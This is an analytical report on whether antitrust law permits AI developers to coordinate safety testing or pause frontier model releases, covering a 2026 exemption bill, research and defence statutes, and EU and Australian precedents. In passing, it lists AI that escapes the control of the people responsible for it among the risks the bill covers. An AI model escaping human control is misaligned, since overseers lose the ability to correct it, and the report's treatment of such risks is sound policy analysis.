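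In a July 2020 letter, the Department said that Avanci's platform, which lets companies license many firms' 5G wireless patents in one transaction, was unlikely to harm competition. According to ICLE, a key safeguard was that each owner could still license its patents separately. A, B and C could offer a similar safeguard in a testing programme by leaving each company free to release its models whatever the others did. They could not offer it in a coordinated limit, because members of a limit agree to give up that freedom.

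A favourable letter is still useful. According to its regulations, the Department has never brought a criminal case over conduct that a company fully disclosed in such a request. That would matter to executives, who can go to prison for the worst violations of the Sherman Act. A judge in a private case might also find the Department's reasoning persuasive, but would be free to reject it.

But the letter states only the Department's intentions on the day it is written, and the people in charge can change quickly. The head of the antitrust division left in February 2026, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Assefi and then Woodward ran the division in the meantime, and a letter from either would not bind a successor.

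The letter does not bind state attorneys general either. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case. In April a jury found that the company had broken the law, as Semafor reported. States and private plaintiffs could similarly challenge an agreement between AI developers even if the Department had approved it.

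Woodward said in mid-September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. By October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their preference for an exemption makes sense if they want a limit, because requesting a letter would reveal their plan, and if the Department refused to approve it, plaintiffs would quote the refusal in court.

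### The case that existing law is enough

Woodward thinks that existing antitrust law can accommodate coordination on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division under President Biden, agrees that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, because the antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, also under Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. The agreement is striking because Woodward served an administration with a very different view of antitrust enforcement from Biden's.

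They are probably right about jailbreaks, incident reports and common tests. The Forum's members have exchanged such information since 2025, and the agencies approved of something similar in 2014. But none of the three has said competitors may agree to slow down. Mondaq quotes Kanter as saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, while Amodei believes they do. If Kanter is right, the companies don't need a limit, and whether one would be legal hardly matters.

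Khan's argument also implies that a limit would be unnecessary if the law punished unsafe products quickly and heavily enough. But few courts have decided who pays when an AI agent causes damage, so developers may expect to gain far more from an early release than to lose.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", but accept that the companies might hold safety talks. They propose a way to structure these talks until Washington has better leadership. To reduce antitrust risk, trade associations already typically have an antitrust lawyer attend their meetings, keep members to a written agenda, and stop them if they begin to discuss prices or output. A lawyer's supervision might have helped the European carmakers, whose technical meetings on AdBlue turned into an agreement not to compete. It would also give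 A, B and C a record to show a judge, but if they agreed at a supervised meeting to cap their training, the record would prove the agreement.

In the November exchange, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors how antitrust law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most contributors opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several recommended business review letters, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another liked the idea of a letter but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well. One opponent of an exemption preferred regulation that applies before a model's release, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to be careful.

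The contributors' main worry was that companies would use safety as an excuse for anticompetitive agreements. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and the antitrust agencies lack the expertise. There was also concern that agencies that accepted safety as a defence might soon have to accept every other fashionable social goal.

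This objection also weakens the case for guidance, although the contributor who made it favoured guidance. If *Professional Engineers* prevents a judge from considering safety, the agencies cannot change that by publishing a statement. Guidance works best when the conduct is already lawful and the companies only need reassurance.

### Standards set by a professional body

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe suggests that a limit might be easier to defend in court if AI professionals, rather than AI companies, made the rules. A body comparable to the American Medical Association would adopt an ethical standard that prohibited its members from building unsafe AI. He thinks there is a respectable argument that courts should judge such a standard under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, but he does not claim that they would uphold it.

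Courts sometimes treat professional rules more leniently because clients find it hard to judge a professional's work. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without a fuller inquiry, partly because patients cannot easily check what dentists claim. A company that buys an AI model similarly cannot easily tell how the model will behave in unusual circumstances. O'Keefe thinks the standard would qualify for this leniency only if it corrected a market failure of this kind, came from a professional body, and had no direct effect on price or output.

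The condition on output is the hardest to meet. A rule requiring engineers to test a model for dangerous behaviour before they finish it could qualify, but a rule barring them from working on training runs above a stated size would restrict output almost as directly as an agreement between A, B and C. O'Keefe's proposal therefore suits common safety standards better than it suits caps. Professional status also does not guarantee success, since the engineers who lost in 1978 had a professional society.

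One advantage of the proposal over an agreement between companies is that it could reach developers D and E. An engineer who moved from A to D would still have the ethical obligation. But nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so D could hire people who had never joined the professional body. More than a thousand people from AI companies signed the July statement on pacing, which suggests that such a body could find members, but signing a statement is much easier than refusing an assignment from an employer. The developers would also have to stay out of the body's decisions. If A, B and C paid for it and chose its leaders, a court could well treat its rules as an agreement between them.

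### What private suits deter

All of these options leave the developers exposed to private suits. Woodward offered to meet the companies on 17 September, and the *Buist* plaintiffs sued four of them the next day.

The rules on costs and damages favour plaintiffs in such cases. If the subscribers win, the companies must pay the subscribers' legal fees, but a company that wins normally still pays its own. Each member of an illegal agreement is also liable for all the damage it caused. If a court awarded $240 million against A, B and C, the plaintiffs could collect all of it from A, which could not make B and C contribute. A might therefore refuse to join even a sensible programme if it expected B or C to behave badly.

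It is less certain how much this deters a large developer. Suppose A sees a 10 per cent chance of being sued over a joint testing programme. A lawsuit would cost $20 million to defend, with a 5 per cent chance of losing a further $240 million. The expected cost of a lawsuit is therefore $32 million, and the expected cost of joining the programme is $3.2 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A may worry more about having to hand over internal records and about a case distracting its managers for years. Because the the benefit of joint testing goes largely to the public, even a fairly small risk could persuade A not to take part.

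The developers' behaviour so far suggests that the law discourages some cooperation without preventing it. They set up the Forum's exchange, tested each other's released models, and began sharing information on copying while unsure of their legal position. ICLE argues that the real harm lies in projects that companies abandon or never start. This is plausible, but such projects leave little evidence, and some may have involved cooperation that antitrust law is supposed to deter. The carmakers' joint work on pollution, for instance, would probably have done less harm if their lawyers had been more cautious.

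New guidance would reduce the risk somewhat, because a judge might rely on it to dismiss a weak case early. Only Congress could take away the right to sue over a coordinated limit or reduce the damages a successful plaintiff could collect.

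## The exemption sought from Congress, and the statutes it could follow

Some members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption for AI companies months before Amodei asked for a waiver. Their bill would let competitors agree to delay or limit AI if they first notified the Justice Department, but they would not need its approval. Two older statutes also protect some agreements between competitors, on stricter terms. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, and Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies that carry out agreements sponsored by the government.

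### How the exemption reached the defence bill

In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute was drafting an early version of the exemption, a short bill that would have let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead thought the draft had considerable merit, but its main clause did not mention delaying or limiting development.

The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) added that. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the amendment in June 2026, apparently for the House version of the annual defence bill. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment to the Senate version. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so members often try to attach measures that might never get a vote of their own.

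Ten days later Schiff, Banks, Latta and George Whitesides, a House Democrat, introduced the exemption as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Five Republicans and four Democrats co-sponsored it in the House, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, emphasises espionage and the copying of American models. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says companies could share threat information, and mentions coordinated action only when describing the notice they must give. A reader of these documents could easily miss that the bill would also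 legalise a joint pause.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. They failed to keep it there, and it is unclear why. The Congressional Record (2026) shows only that the Senate ordered the July amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote.

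Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in late November. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), lawmakers hoped to pass it by the end of the year, and members of both parties wanted to use it to restrict chip exports. It is uncertain whether any draft still contained the antitrust exemption in December. The separate bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

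### What the exemption would cover

The text changed between June and late July in ways that matter for a coordinated limit.

| | House amendment, June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Separate bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors may do about limits | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI | The same | Coordinate, or enter into agreements, to delay or limit AI |
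| Whom they must notify first | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| When AI that improves itself counts as a risk | It creates a "reasonable risk" of another listed harm | The same | It creates a "substantial risk" of another listed harm |

Under either amendment, a judge could have held that developers may tell one another their training plans but may not promise to hold a model back. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) removes that doubt by protecting the agreement itself. It covers limits on developing, training, testing, evaluating, releasing, deploying or using AI.

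The agreement must address a listed security risk. The list includes help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes the control of the people responsible for it. It also includes theft or misuse by certain foreign states, and weaknesses that let intruders steal or copy a model. Most of the dangers Amodei describes would fit on this list, but job losses and misinformation would not.

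Suppose A's newest model can break into banks' networks, and A, B and C agree to hold back any model with that ability until it passes a common test. Under the separate bill, they would write to the head of the antitrust division, naming the risk and describing the restriction. They could start the next day, because the bill has no waiting period. The Department would have to keep the notice secret, so D, E and the members' customers might never learn of the agreement.

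If a subscriber did find out and sued, A, B and C would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. "Exclusive" allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of what the companies did. A pause after a failed hacking test might qualify. A general cap on computation would be harder to defend, because it addresses no particular danger and could save the companies a lot of money. Plaintiffs would probably quote Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing lets developers work on safety without giving up commercial advantage.

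The exemption would therefore do more to help A, B and C win lawsuits than to help them avoid them. Suppose a suit over their limit costs $20 million to defend, and they have a 50 per cent chance of losing $240 million. The expected cost is $140 million. If the exemption cuts the chance of losing to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to $44 million, but they still have to hand over their records and explain their motives to a court.

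The bill also has an odd gap. Its list of conduct that remains illegal, such as price-fixing and boycotts, restricts only the clause on sharing information. Price-fixing would fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a boycott might not, since A, B and C could jointly refuse to supply a customer they consider dangerous and describe this as limiting the use of AI.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement, but would have to show that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. This might happen if developers A, B and C paused and developer D, with weaker safeguards, took the lead. This is a sensible check on leakage, but it works only if the Attorney General learns enough about D's safeguards to make the case.

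### The objections, and the case for an exemption

By October the companies' request for an exemption had met hostility in Washington. Law360 reported that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier against rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

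The two requests are compatible, however. A company that wants every developer bound by law may still want an agreement in the meantime, which is how Amodei explained his own position. A limit on the members' own models also does not keep rivals out. If A is six months ahead of D and delays its next model by two months, its lead shrinks to four months. A company that wanted only to protect itself from competition would be unlikely to start by giving up part of its lead.

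The moat objection is stronger if A, B and C combine the limit with foreclosure, or lobby for a licence that only large companies can afford. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only limits on the members' own models. The 2026 bill is broader, because it covers agreements to limit "artificial intelligence" without specifying whose.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the companies of seeking a cartel. This objection is harder to answer, because companies that agree to a limit gain from restraining one another even if outsiders also benefit. Suppose companies A, B and C each spend $10 billion a year on training, largely to stop the other two from taking their customers. If all three put off training for three months, each can postpone about $2.5 billion of spending without losing customers to the other two. They would have this incentive even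 if the models were not dangerous.

A supporter of the exemption can concede most of this, since developers need an exemption because a court might well treat their agreement as a cartel. Congress has also let competitors act together before. Since 1922, for example, farmers have been free to market their crops through cooperatives. It matters more whether anybody checks that the restraint serves its stated purpose. Under the 2026 bill, the companies would at first judge that for themselves, and a court would review their judgement only if somebody sued.

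Some Republican senators rejected even an exemption for safety discussions. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports that two of them responded to the idea on 15 September. Banks is also a Republican, so the party was divided. According to PYMNTS, smaller technology companies also had doubts, because an exemption might strengthen the largest developers.

The usual reply is that legal uncertainty prevents useful work. An article in Just Security adds that adversaries can acquire dangerous capabilities more easily because developers cannot act together against copying. It recommends the bill as a remedy and cites the 2015 exemption for cybersecurity information as a precedent.

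That precedent covers only information, so it does little to justify an exemption for limits on development. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge anyway, so an exemption would mainly provide certainty. An exemption matters much more for a coordinated pause, which might otherwise be illegal, but critics also have the best reason to distrust that part of the bill.

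Felstead's proposal for pauses has more conditions than the 2026 bill. He would protect a restriction on output only if the companies could show that it reduced a risk. They would also have to agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, in response to a specific safety event such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous new capability.

The bill meets these conditions only in part. Courts could review an agreement afterwards, but the notice would be secret and the protection would never expire. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public description of how A's model breaks into banks would help criminals. But the Department could publish the members' names, the kind of risk and the length of the pause without revealing the method. A fixed end date would be even easier to add, and A, B and C would then have to justify the pause again to continue it.

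### What enforcers have learned from airlines

The Justice Department has experience with antitrust immunity for competitors because American law allows the Department of Transportation to grant it to international airline alliances. Members of an alliance may then coordinate schedules and share revenue, which would ordinarily be illegal. In *Clearing the Runway for Unfettered Competition in the Airline Industry*, Kallay (2025), then the antitrust division's deputy head for international matters, draws lessons from two recent cases.

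Airlines have to pass a test before they get immunity. The Department of Transportation must reject an alliance that would substantially reduce competition unless it meets a serious transport need or provides important public benefits. Even then, the department must reject the alliance if a reasonably available and materially less anticompetitive alternative would achieve the same thing. The Justice Department can comment on the application, and the Department of Transportation can attach conditions to its approval.

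In 2016 Delta and Aeromexico won immunity for a joint venture on routes between the United States and Mexico. They had to give up some take-off and landing slots so that other airlines could compete. The Mexican government later confiscated slots at Mexico City's airport and kept a slot allocation system that favoured Aeromexico. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation ended the immunity, partly because rivals could no longer easily enter or expand.

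Kallay concludes that immunity should be narrow because the conditions that justified it may change, a concern that applies strongly to AI. Suppose Congress protects a limit agreed by developers A, B and C while D and E have plenty of chips and could soon compete with them. If a shortage later prevents D and E from training comparable models, the same limit harms customers more, because they can't switch to a competitor. Under the 2026 bill, the protection would continue unless the members' purpose had changed or the limit had started to increase the danger.

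Her second case is an alliance that never had immunity. American Airlines and JetBlue modelled their partnership in the north-eastern United States on the immune international alliances, and coordinated capacity and revenue in a similar way. The Justice Department sued in 2021. A court found in 2023 that the partnership had effectively ended competition between the two airlines in the region, and the Supreme Court declined to hear American's appeal in 2025. Kallay thinks that exemptions encourage other companies to copy the protected conduct or seek exemptions of their own. If A, B and C could lawfully delay their models, chipmakers or cloud providers might decide that their industries also needed pacing.

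Kallay speaks for an agency that enforces the antitrust laws and can be expected to dislike exceptions to them. But a 2018 Justice Department roundtable reached a similar consensus, that Congress should not enact new exemptions and should consider ending old ones. The airline cases also provide some support for supervised immunity. The Department of Transportation approved the Mexican venture on conditions, monitored the results, and withdrew the approval, although that took nine years.

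### Protection for joint research

For pauses, Felstead would prefer that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when companies argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to bodies that set standards in 2004.

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable only for single damages, the plaintiff's actual loss. The agencies publish the members' names and the venture's general purpose. A venture that wins in court can recover its legal fees in some circumstances, for example if the claim was frivolous.

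A joint testing laboratory would probably qualify under the Act if A, B and C signed a contract to design tests, run them and exchange the results, because the Act covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information. The working group that OpenAI's policy chief described in September might not qualify, because the rule-of-reason protection applies to people who make or perform a contract.

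Suppose the laboratory breaks the law and costs customers $80 million. After notification, the members would owe that amount instead of $240 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. The agencies could still ask a court to close the laboratory.

The Act would not protect the promise to hold models back. It excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides a product, apart from a few exceptions for what the venture itself produces or develops. It also excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, with a narrow exception for protecting confidential information. A's next model is A's own product, and training it is A's own research, so the Act would not cover a cap on either. The exclusions make sense for a law meant to encourage research, because companies could otherwise use a small joint project as cover for agreeing to do less elsewhere.

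If A, B and C put the promise in the same contract as the laboratory, a court could apply the Act to the laboratory and ordinary antitrust law to the promise. They would then face $80 million in damages for harm caused by the testing and $240 million for the same amount of harm caused by the delay. They could still argue that the promise is an ancillary restraint, but the Act would not help them.

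Felstead would fill this gap with an exception for safety-driven pauses that meet his conditions. His amendment would exempt the pause from the per se rule, and the members would pay only single damages if they lost. They could still lose, because the Act requires judges to consider all relevant factors "affecting competition", and the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that public safety in itself is not one of them. Unless Congress instructed judges to count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit, A, B and C would have to rely on arguments such as Lawrence's, that preventing a disaster increases output in the long run.

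### Agreements sponsored by the government

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is already in force and gives stronger protection. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for future research, but it may be the closest American model for a supervised limit. It lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Companies that carry out such an agreement get a defence against federal and state antitrust suits, both civil and criminal.

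The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were competing for masks, gowns and ventilators. Manufacturers and distributors could direct supplies to the worst-hit places by comparing their stocks and dividing up deliveries. These companies needed protection because competitors who divide up customers usually break the per se rule.

The government had to start the process, because Section 708 requires it to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparedness before it consults companies. President Trump delegated his authority to two cabinet secretaries in March 2020, and FEMA became the sponsor. It held a public meeting on a draft agreement in May. The law requires at least seven days' notice of such meetings and a full transcript. A government official must chair them, and representatives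 of the Attorney General and the FTC must take part.

The sponsor then had to certify that the agreement was necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, had to find that the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose without an agreement or with a less anticompetitive one. The agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, nearly five months after the president's delegation. Some distributors had meanwhile been working together under a business review letter that the Justice Department issued in April.

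Companies worked out who would supply what in plans of action separate from the general agreement. Each plan covered a particular kind of goods, such as protective equipment, and FEMA supervised the meetings. Participants had to keep records of their meetings and communications for five years and let the sponsor and the antitrust agencies inspect them. An agreement under Section 708 expires after five years, in this case in August 2025, unless officials repeat the certification and the finding. The Attorney General can end or change an agreement sooner.

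The defence covers only what the approved agreement permits. If two distributors had used a FEMA meeting to raise the price of masks, they would have had no protection. A company using the defence has to prove that it followed the rules, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

A, B and C could not start this process themselves. They would have to persuade the president or his delegate that frontier models threaten the national defence. The statute's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that could disable power grids might well count as a threat, but a general concern that AI is advancing too fast probably would not be enough.

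The sponsor would then announce a meeting. D could attend and explain that the proposed test favours A's kind of model, and E might argue that a two-month pause would do as much good as a six-month one. Customers could describe how a delay would harm them. The Attorney General would have to consider whether A, B and C could achieve the same safety by exchanging test results and deciding separately what to do. This process is much like the last stages of the rule of reason, except that the companies would get an answer before they acted.

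Suppose the government approves a plan under which A, B and C hold back any model that can disable a power grid until it passes an agreed test. If a subscriber sues over a delayed model, A can use the plan and the records of the meetings in its defence. It does not have to prove, as it would under the 2026 bill, that safety was its exclusive purpose. If A also delays a harmless model to save money, it has no defence for that delay. Section 708 can also excuse a breach of contract that such a plan causes during an emergency, such as A's failure to deliver the new model to a business customer by a promised date.

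Unlike a coordinated limit, FEMA's pandemic agreement was meant to increase supply. Nothing in Section 708 restricts it to that purpose, but officials would be using it in an unfamiliar way, and plaintiffs would probably argue that Congress never meant it to cover a joint decision to produce less. The members' best answer would be the Attorney General's published finding that no milder agreement was enough.

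The process may also be too slow. Amodei feared in September 2026 that a dangerous group of agents could appear within six to twelve months. If approval took as long as it did in 2020, developers would lose much of that time before they could rely on one another. Officials could approve a general agreement in advance and leave the details to later plans, as FEMA did. A failed test would then require only a new plan.

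Section 708 also depends heavily on the president. A president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" has little reason to sponsor a slowdown, and another might use the power to favour companies he likes. Because these agreements are voluntary, D and E could also attend every meeting, decline to sign, and keep training.

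## Two industry limits that competition regulators reviewed

In 2000 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. For many years Australia's competition regulator let infant formula companies agree to restrict their advertising, but in 2025 it refused to renew its approval. In both cases competitors designed a limit for a purpose other than competition, and a regulator had to decide whether the public gained enough from it.

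### The washing-machine agreement

An EU label grades washing machines from A to G by the electricity they use per kilogram of laundry. In September 1997 most European makers agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making or importing machines in classes E, F and G after the end of that year, and in class D after 1999, with a few exceptions, such as very small machines. They also promised to help bring the industry's average use down to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram by the end of 2000. Each company sent its figures to an independent consultant, and its competitors saw only the totals.

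The members held about 90 per cent of the European market, and about 95 per cent once others had joined. The European Commission found in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) that they had restricted competition. Some makers had concentrated on efficient machines, while classes D to G made up more than a third of some large makers' output. Under the agreement, the efficient makers could be sure that no other member would offer a cheaper class E machine. This mattered because sales had stopped growing and most buyers were replacing an old machine. Customers would lose 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, although classes D to G accounted for only 10 or 11 per cent of sales in 1997.

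Prices were also likely to rise. The Commission estimated that bringing a machine up to class C would cost between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2 to 11.5 per cent of the average selling price. According to the makers' own figures, an average of 0.23 kilowatt-hours, slightly stricter than their target, would raise prices by 1 to 2 per cent in northern Europe and by 8 to 14 per cent in southern Europe and the United Kingdom, where people bought more of the inefficient machines.

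### How the Commission applied Article 101(3)

The agreement therefore needed an exemption under what is now Article 101(3). The members had to show that it promoted technical or economic progress (or improved production or distribution), that consumers would get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction was indispensable, and that the agreement would not allow them to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

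Progress was easy to show. The makers aimed to cut the electricity use of new machines by at least 15 to 20 per cent. CECED estimated that this would save 7.5 terawatt-hours by 2015, compared with the 38 terawatt-hours that Europe's washing machines used in 1995. But the Commission calculated that efficiency would still have improved by 20 per cent without any agreement, in eight years instead of four.

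To judge whether consumers would receive a fair share of the benefits, the Commission looked first at buyers. Lower electricity bills would make up for the higher price within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted about 12 years. The Commission then put a value on the cleaner air.

| Pollutant | Reduction by 2010 (CECED's estimate) | Value per tonne (Commission's estimate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
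| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

The totals, found by simple multiplication, add up to between €230 million and €360 million, probably per year. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, although it did not publish the full calculation. It added that these benefits would give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. That reasoning would be very useful to AI developers, because a subscriber who waits two months for a better model gets no personal saving comparable to a lower electricity bill.

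The Commission then considered three milder measures. The makers could have kept only the target for the industry's average, but large retailers might have gone on ordering inefficient machines. They could have relied on information campaigns, but buyers could already see on the label how much electricity a machine used, and they did not take into account the harm that pollution did to other people. An eco-label would have rewarded the best machines but left the worst on sale. The Commission accepted that a minimum standard was indispensable, and noted that each maker could choose how to meet it.

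Finally, the members could still compete in several ways. About 90 per cent of the market already met the standard in 1996, and every maker had access to the necessary technology. Retailers said price, brand and technical features could matter more to buyers than efficiency. Members could also exceed class C, whereas the carmakers in the 2021 emissions case had agreed not to compete on cleaner exhausts.

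Companies outside the agreement could join it, but they were also free to make and import inefficient machines. The Commission counted that freedom in the agreement's favour, because it meant that the members were not closing the market. Outsiders could also have used this freedom to take over the sales that members gave up, but the agreement covered 95 per cent of the market, so there was little room for that.

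The members appear to have done what they promised. CECED (2004) reported an average of 0.208 kilowatt-hours for 2001, well below the target. That is the industry's own figure, and the EU label may have contributed to the result. According to European Sources Online, the Commission also closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters in 2001, after concluding that their benefits outweighed the restrictions.

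### From approval to self-assessment

CECED asked for approval in October 1997 and got it in January 2000, after both deadlines for giving up inefficient machines had passed. (The 1999 in the decision's title is apparently a misprint.) The Commission backdated the exemption to the day of the request, so CECED's members were protected while they waited. But it found that they had begun acting in the spirit of the agreement in 1996, while they were still negotiating, and the exemption did not cover that period. A, B and C could be left unprotected in the same way if they began delaying models while their lawyers were still drafting the agreement.

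Under the rules of 1962, companies had to notify the European Commission of a restrictive agreement to get an exemption, and only the Commission could grant one. The Commission's *White Paper on modernisation of the rules implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) argued that keeping this system would take enormous resources. The EU ended it in May 2004, and national courts and competition authorities can now apply all four conditions. Companies have to judge their own agreements. This works reasonably well for an ordinary distribution contract, because lawyers can consult decades of similar cases, but they have no such cases for a limit on frontier AI.

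In 2023 the Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines on agreements between competitors. It is unlikely to object to a common sustainability standard if companies write it openly, nobody has to adopt it, members may exceed it, and they exchange no more sensitive information than necessary. Other companies must also have access to the standard on fair terms. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members must hold no more than 20 per cent of the market. The Commission also accepts that an agreement may be necessary where a company that acted first would lose out to its rivals, which is the problem AI developers complain of.

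A common safety test could meet these requirements if the Commission accepted AI safety as a form of sustainability. A promise to hold back better models would probably fail the last requirement, since it reduces quality and the members would be large. A, B and C would then have to satisfy Article 101(3) in full. The guidelines are stricter about customers' fair share of the benefits than the Commission was in 2000. Companies may count benefits to the wider public only to the extent that their own customers receive them, and those customers must be no worse off overall.

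Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on environmental agreements in the same year. The guidance is more permissive about agreements that combat climate change, for which companies may count the benefits to all British consumers. The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans, and says it will not fine those that relied on its advice unless they withheld relevant information. The guidance covers only environmental agreements, so AI developers could cite it as a model but could not rely on it.

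Neither text restored the kind of binding exemption that the washing-machine makers had. Companies can again ask the Commission or the British authority for informal advice about a difficult agreement, but that advice, like an American business review letter, does not bind courts or prevent private suits.

### Australia's infant formula code

Australia kept a system of approving agreements in advance. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) may authorise an agreement, and so protect it from lawsuits, when the ACCC is satisfied that the public benefit outweighs any public detriment. In Australian law, "public benefit" can include almost anything of value to the community, such as better health.

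Infant formula companies began their voluntary code in 1992 (Vishnu Priya N, 2025, *Australia regulator denies authorisation for infant formula advertising code*). Manufacturers and importers agreed not to advertise or promote formula for babies up to 12 months old, to protect breastfeeding. The code was part of Australia's response to a World Health Organisation code on breast milk substitutes. *Marketing in Australia of infant formula agreement to continue pending review*, from the ACCC, explains that the Australian code needed authorisation because it restricted marketing by businesses that would otherwise compete. The companies also had something to gain, because a company that stops advertising alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if all of them stop, each can save the money.

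The ACCC renewed the authorisation in July 2021 for about three years. In March 2024 the Infant Nutrition Council, which represents most of the companies, asked for another five years without conditions. In April the government published an independent review, which found the code was no longer fit for purpose, according to the Australian Breastfeeding Association (2025). The reviewers recommended a mandatory code set by law, Food & Drink Business reported.

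The Council argued that the voluntary code should stay in place until the government had decided what to do. Amodei similarly argues that developers should cooperate while they wait for legislation. In October 2024 the health department told the ACCC that the government intended to introduce mandatory controls, but would need about two years.

The ACCC gave the code temporary protection in August 2024, proposed in September to refuse the application, and held a conference with interested parties in October. On 6 February 2025 it issued a final determination refusing authorisation, according to its register. The code ended on 28 February.

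The ACCC objected in its draft decision that the code was voluntary, limited in scope, and unable to deal with much of modern digital marketing, such as social media algorithms and influencer posts, according to Just Food's *Australia regulator reluctant to extend infant formula marketing code*. It repeated these objections in its final decision. Dairy Business MEA's *ACCC rejects infant formula marketing code renewal over competition concerns* (2025) reported that the ACCC also believed the code reduced competition between the companies.

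The code left out some companies and some products. A manufacturer that had not signed could advertise as it liked. A company that had signed could still advertise toddler milk under the same brand, and parents of younger babies would see those advertisements. The Council's guidance on toddler milk was separate from the code. Gaps like these reduce a limit's public benefit much more than its harm to competition, because the members have still agreed not to compete with one another on the products it covers.

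The Australian Breastfeeding Association welcomed the refusal even though it wanted less advertising. A campaigner might understandably think that a weak code makes a strong law less urgent. But after the decision, the Australian Department of Health's *Marketing infant formula in Australia* said only that the government was exploring options for mandatory controls, so for a time neither a code nor a law restrained the companies. The ACCC could reject the voluntary code or attach conditions to it, but it could not impose a code on the companies that had not signed.

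### The developers' limit under the two tests

Suppose that A, B and C agree to hold back any model that can break into banks' networks until it passes a common safety test, and that this delays their next models by two months. The three developers have 30 million subscribers in Europe, who would each have valued the improvement at €4 a month, so the delay costs subscribers €240 million. Suppose also that a serious attack would cost Europeans €50 billion, and that the limit reduces the chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving is €500 million, about twice the cost.

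That would probably be enough of a benefit under the Commission's reasoning in 2000, but it might not be under the 2023 guidelines. If the saving is spread evenly over 450 million people, subscribers receive a fifteenth of it, or about €33 million. They are still €207 million worse off, or about €7 each. The guidelines do let companies count what customers would willingly pay to benefit other people, so A, B and C might close the gap if a good survey showed that subscribers would pay enough. The gap would also be smaller if most Europeans paid for their models.

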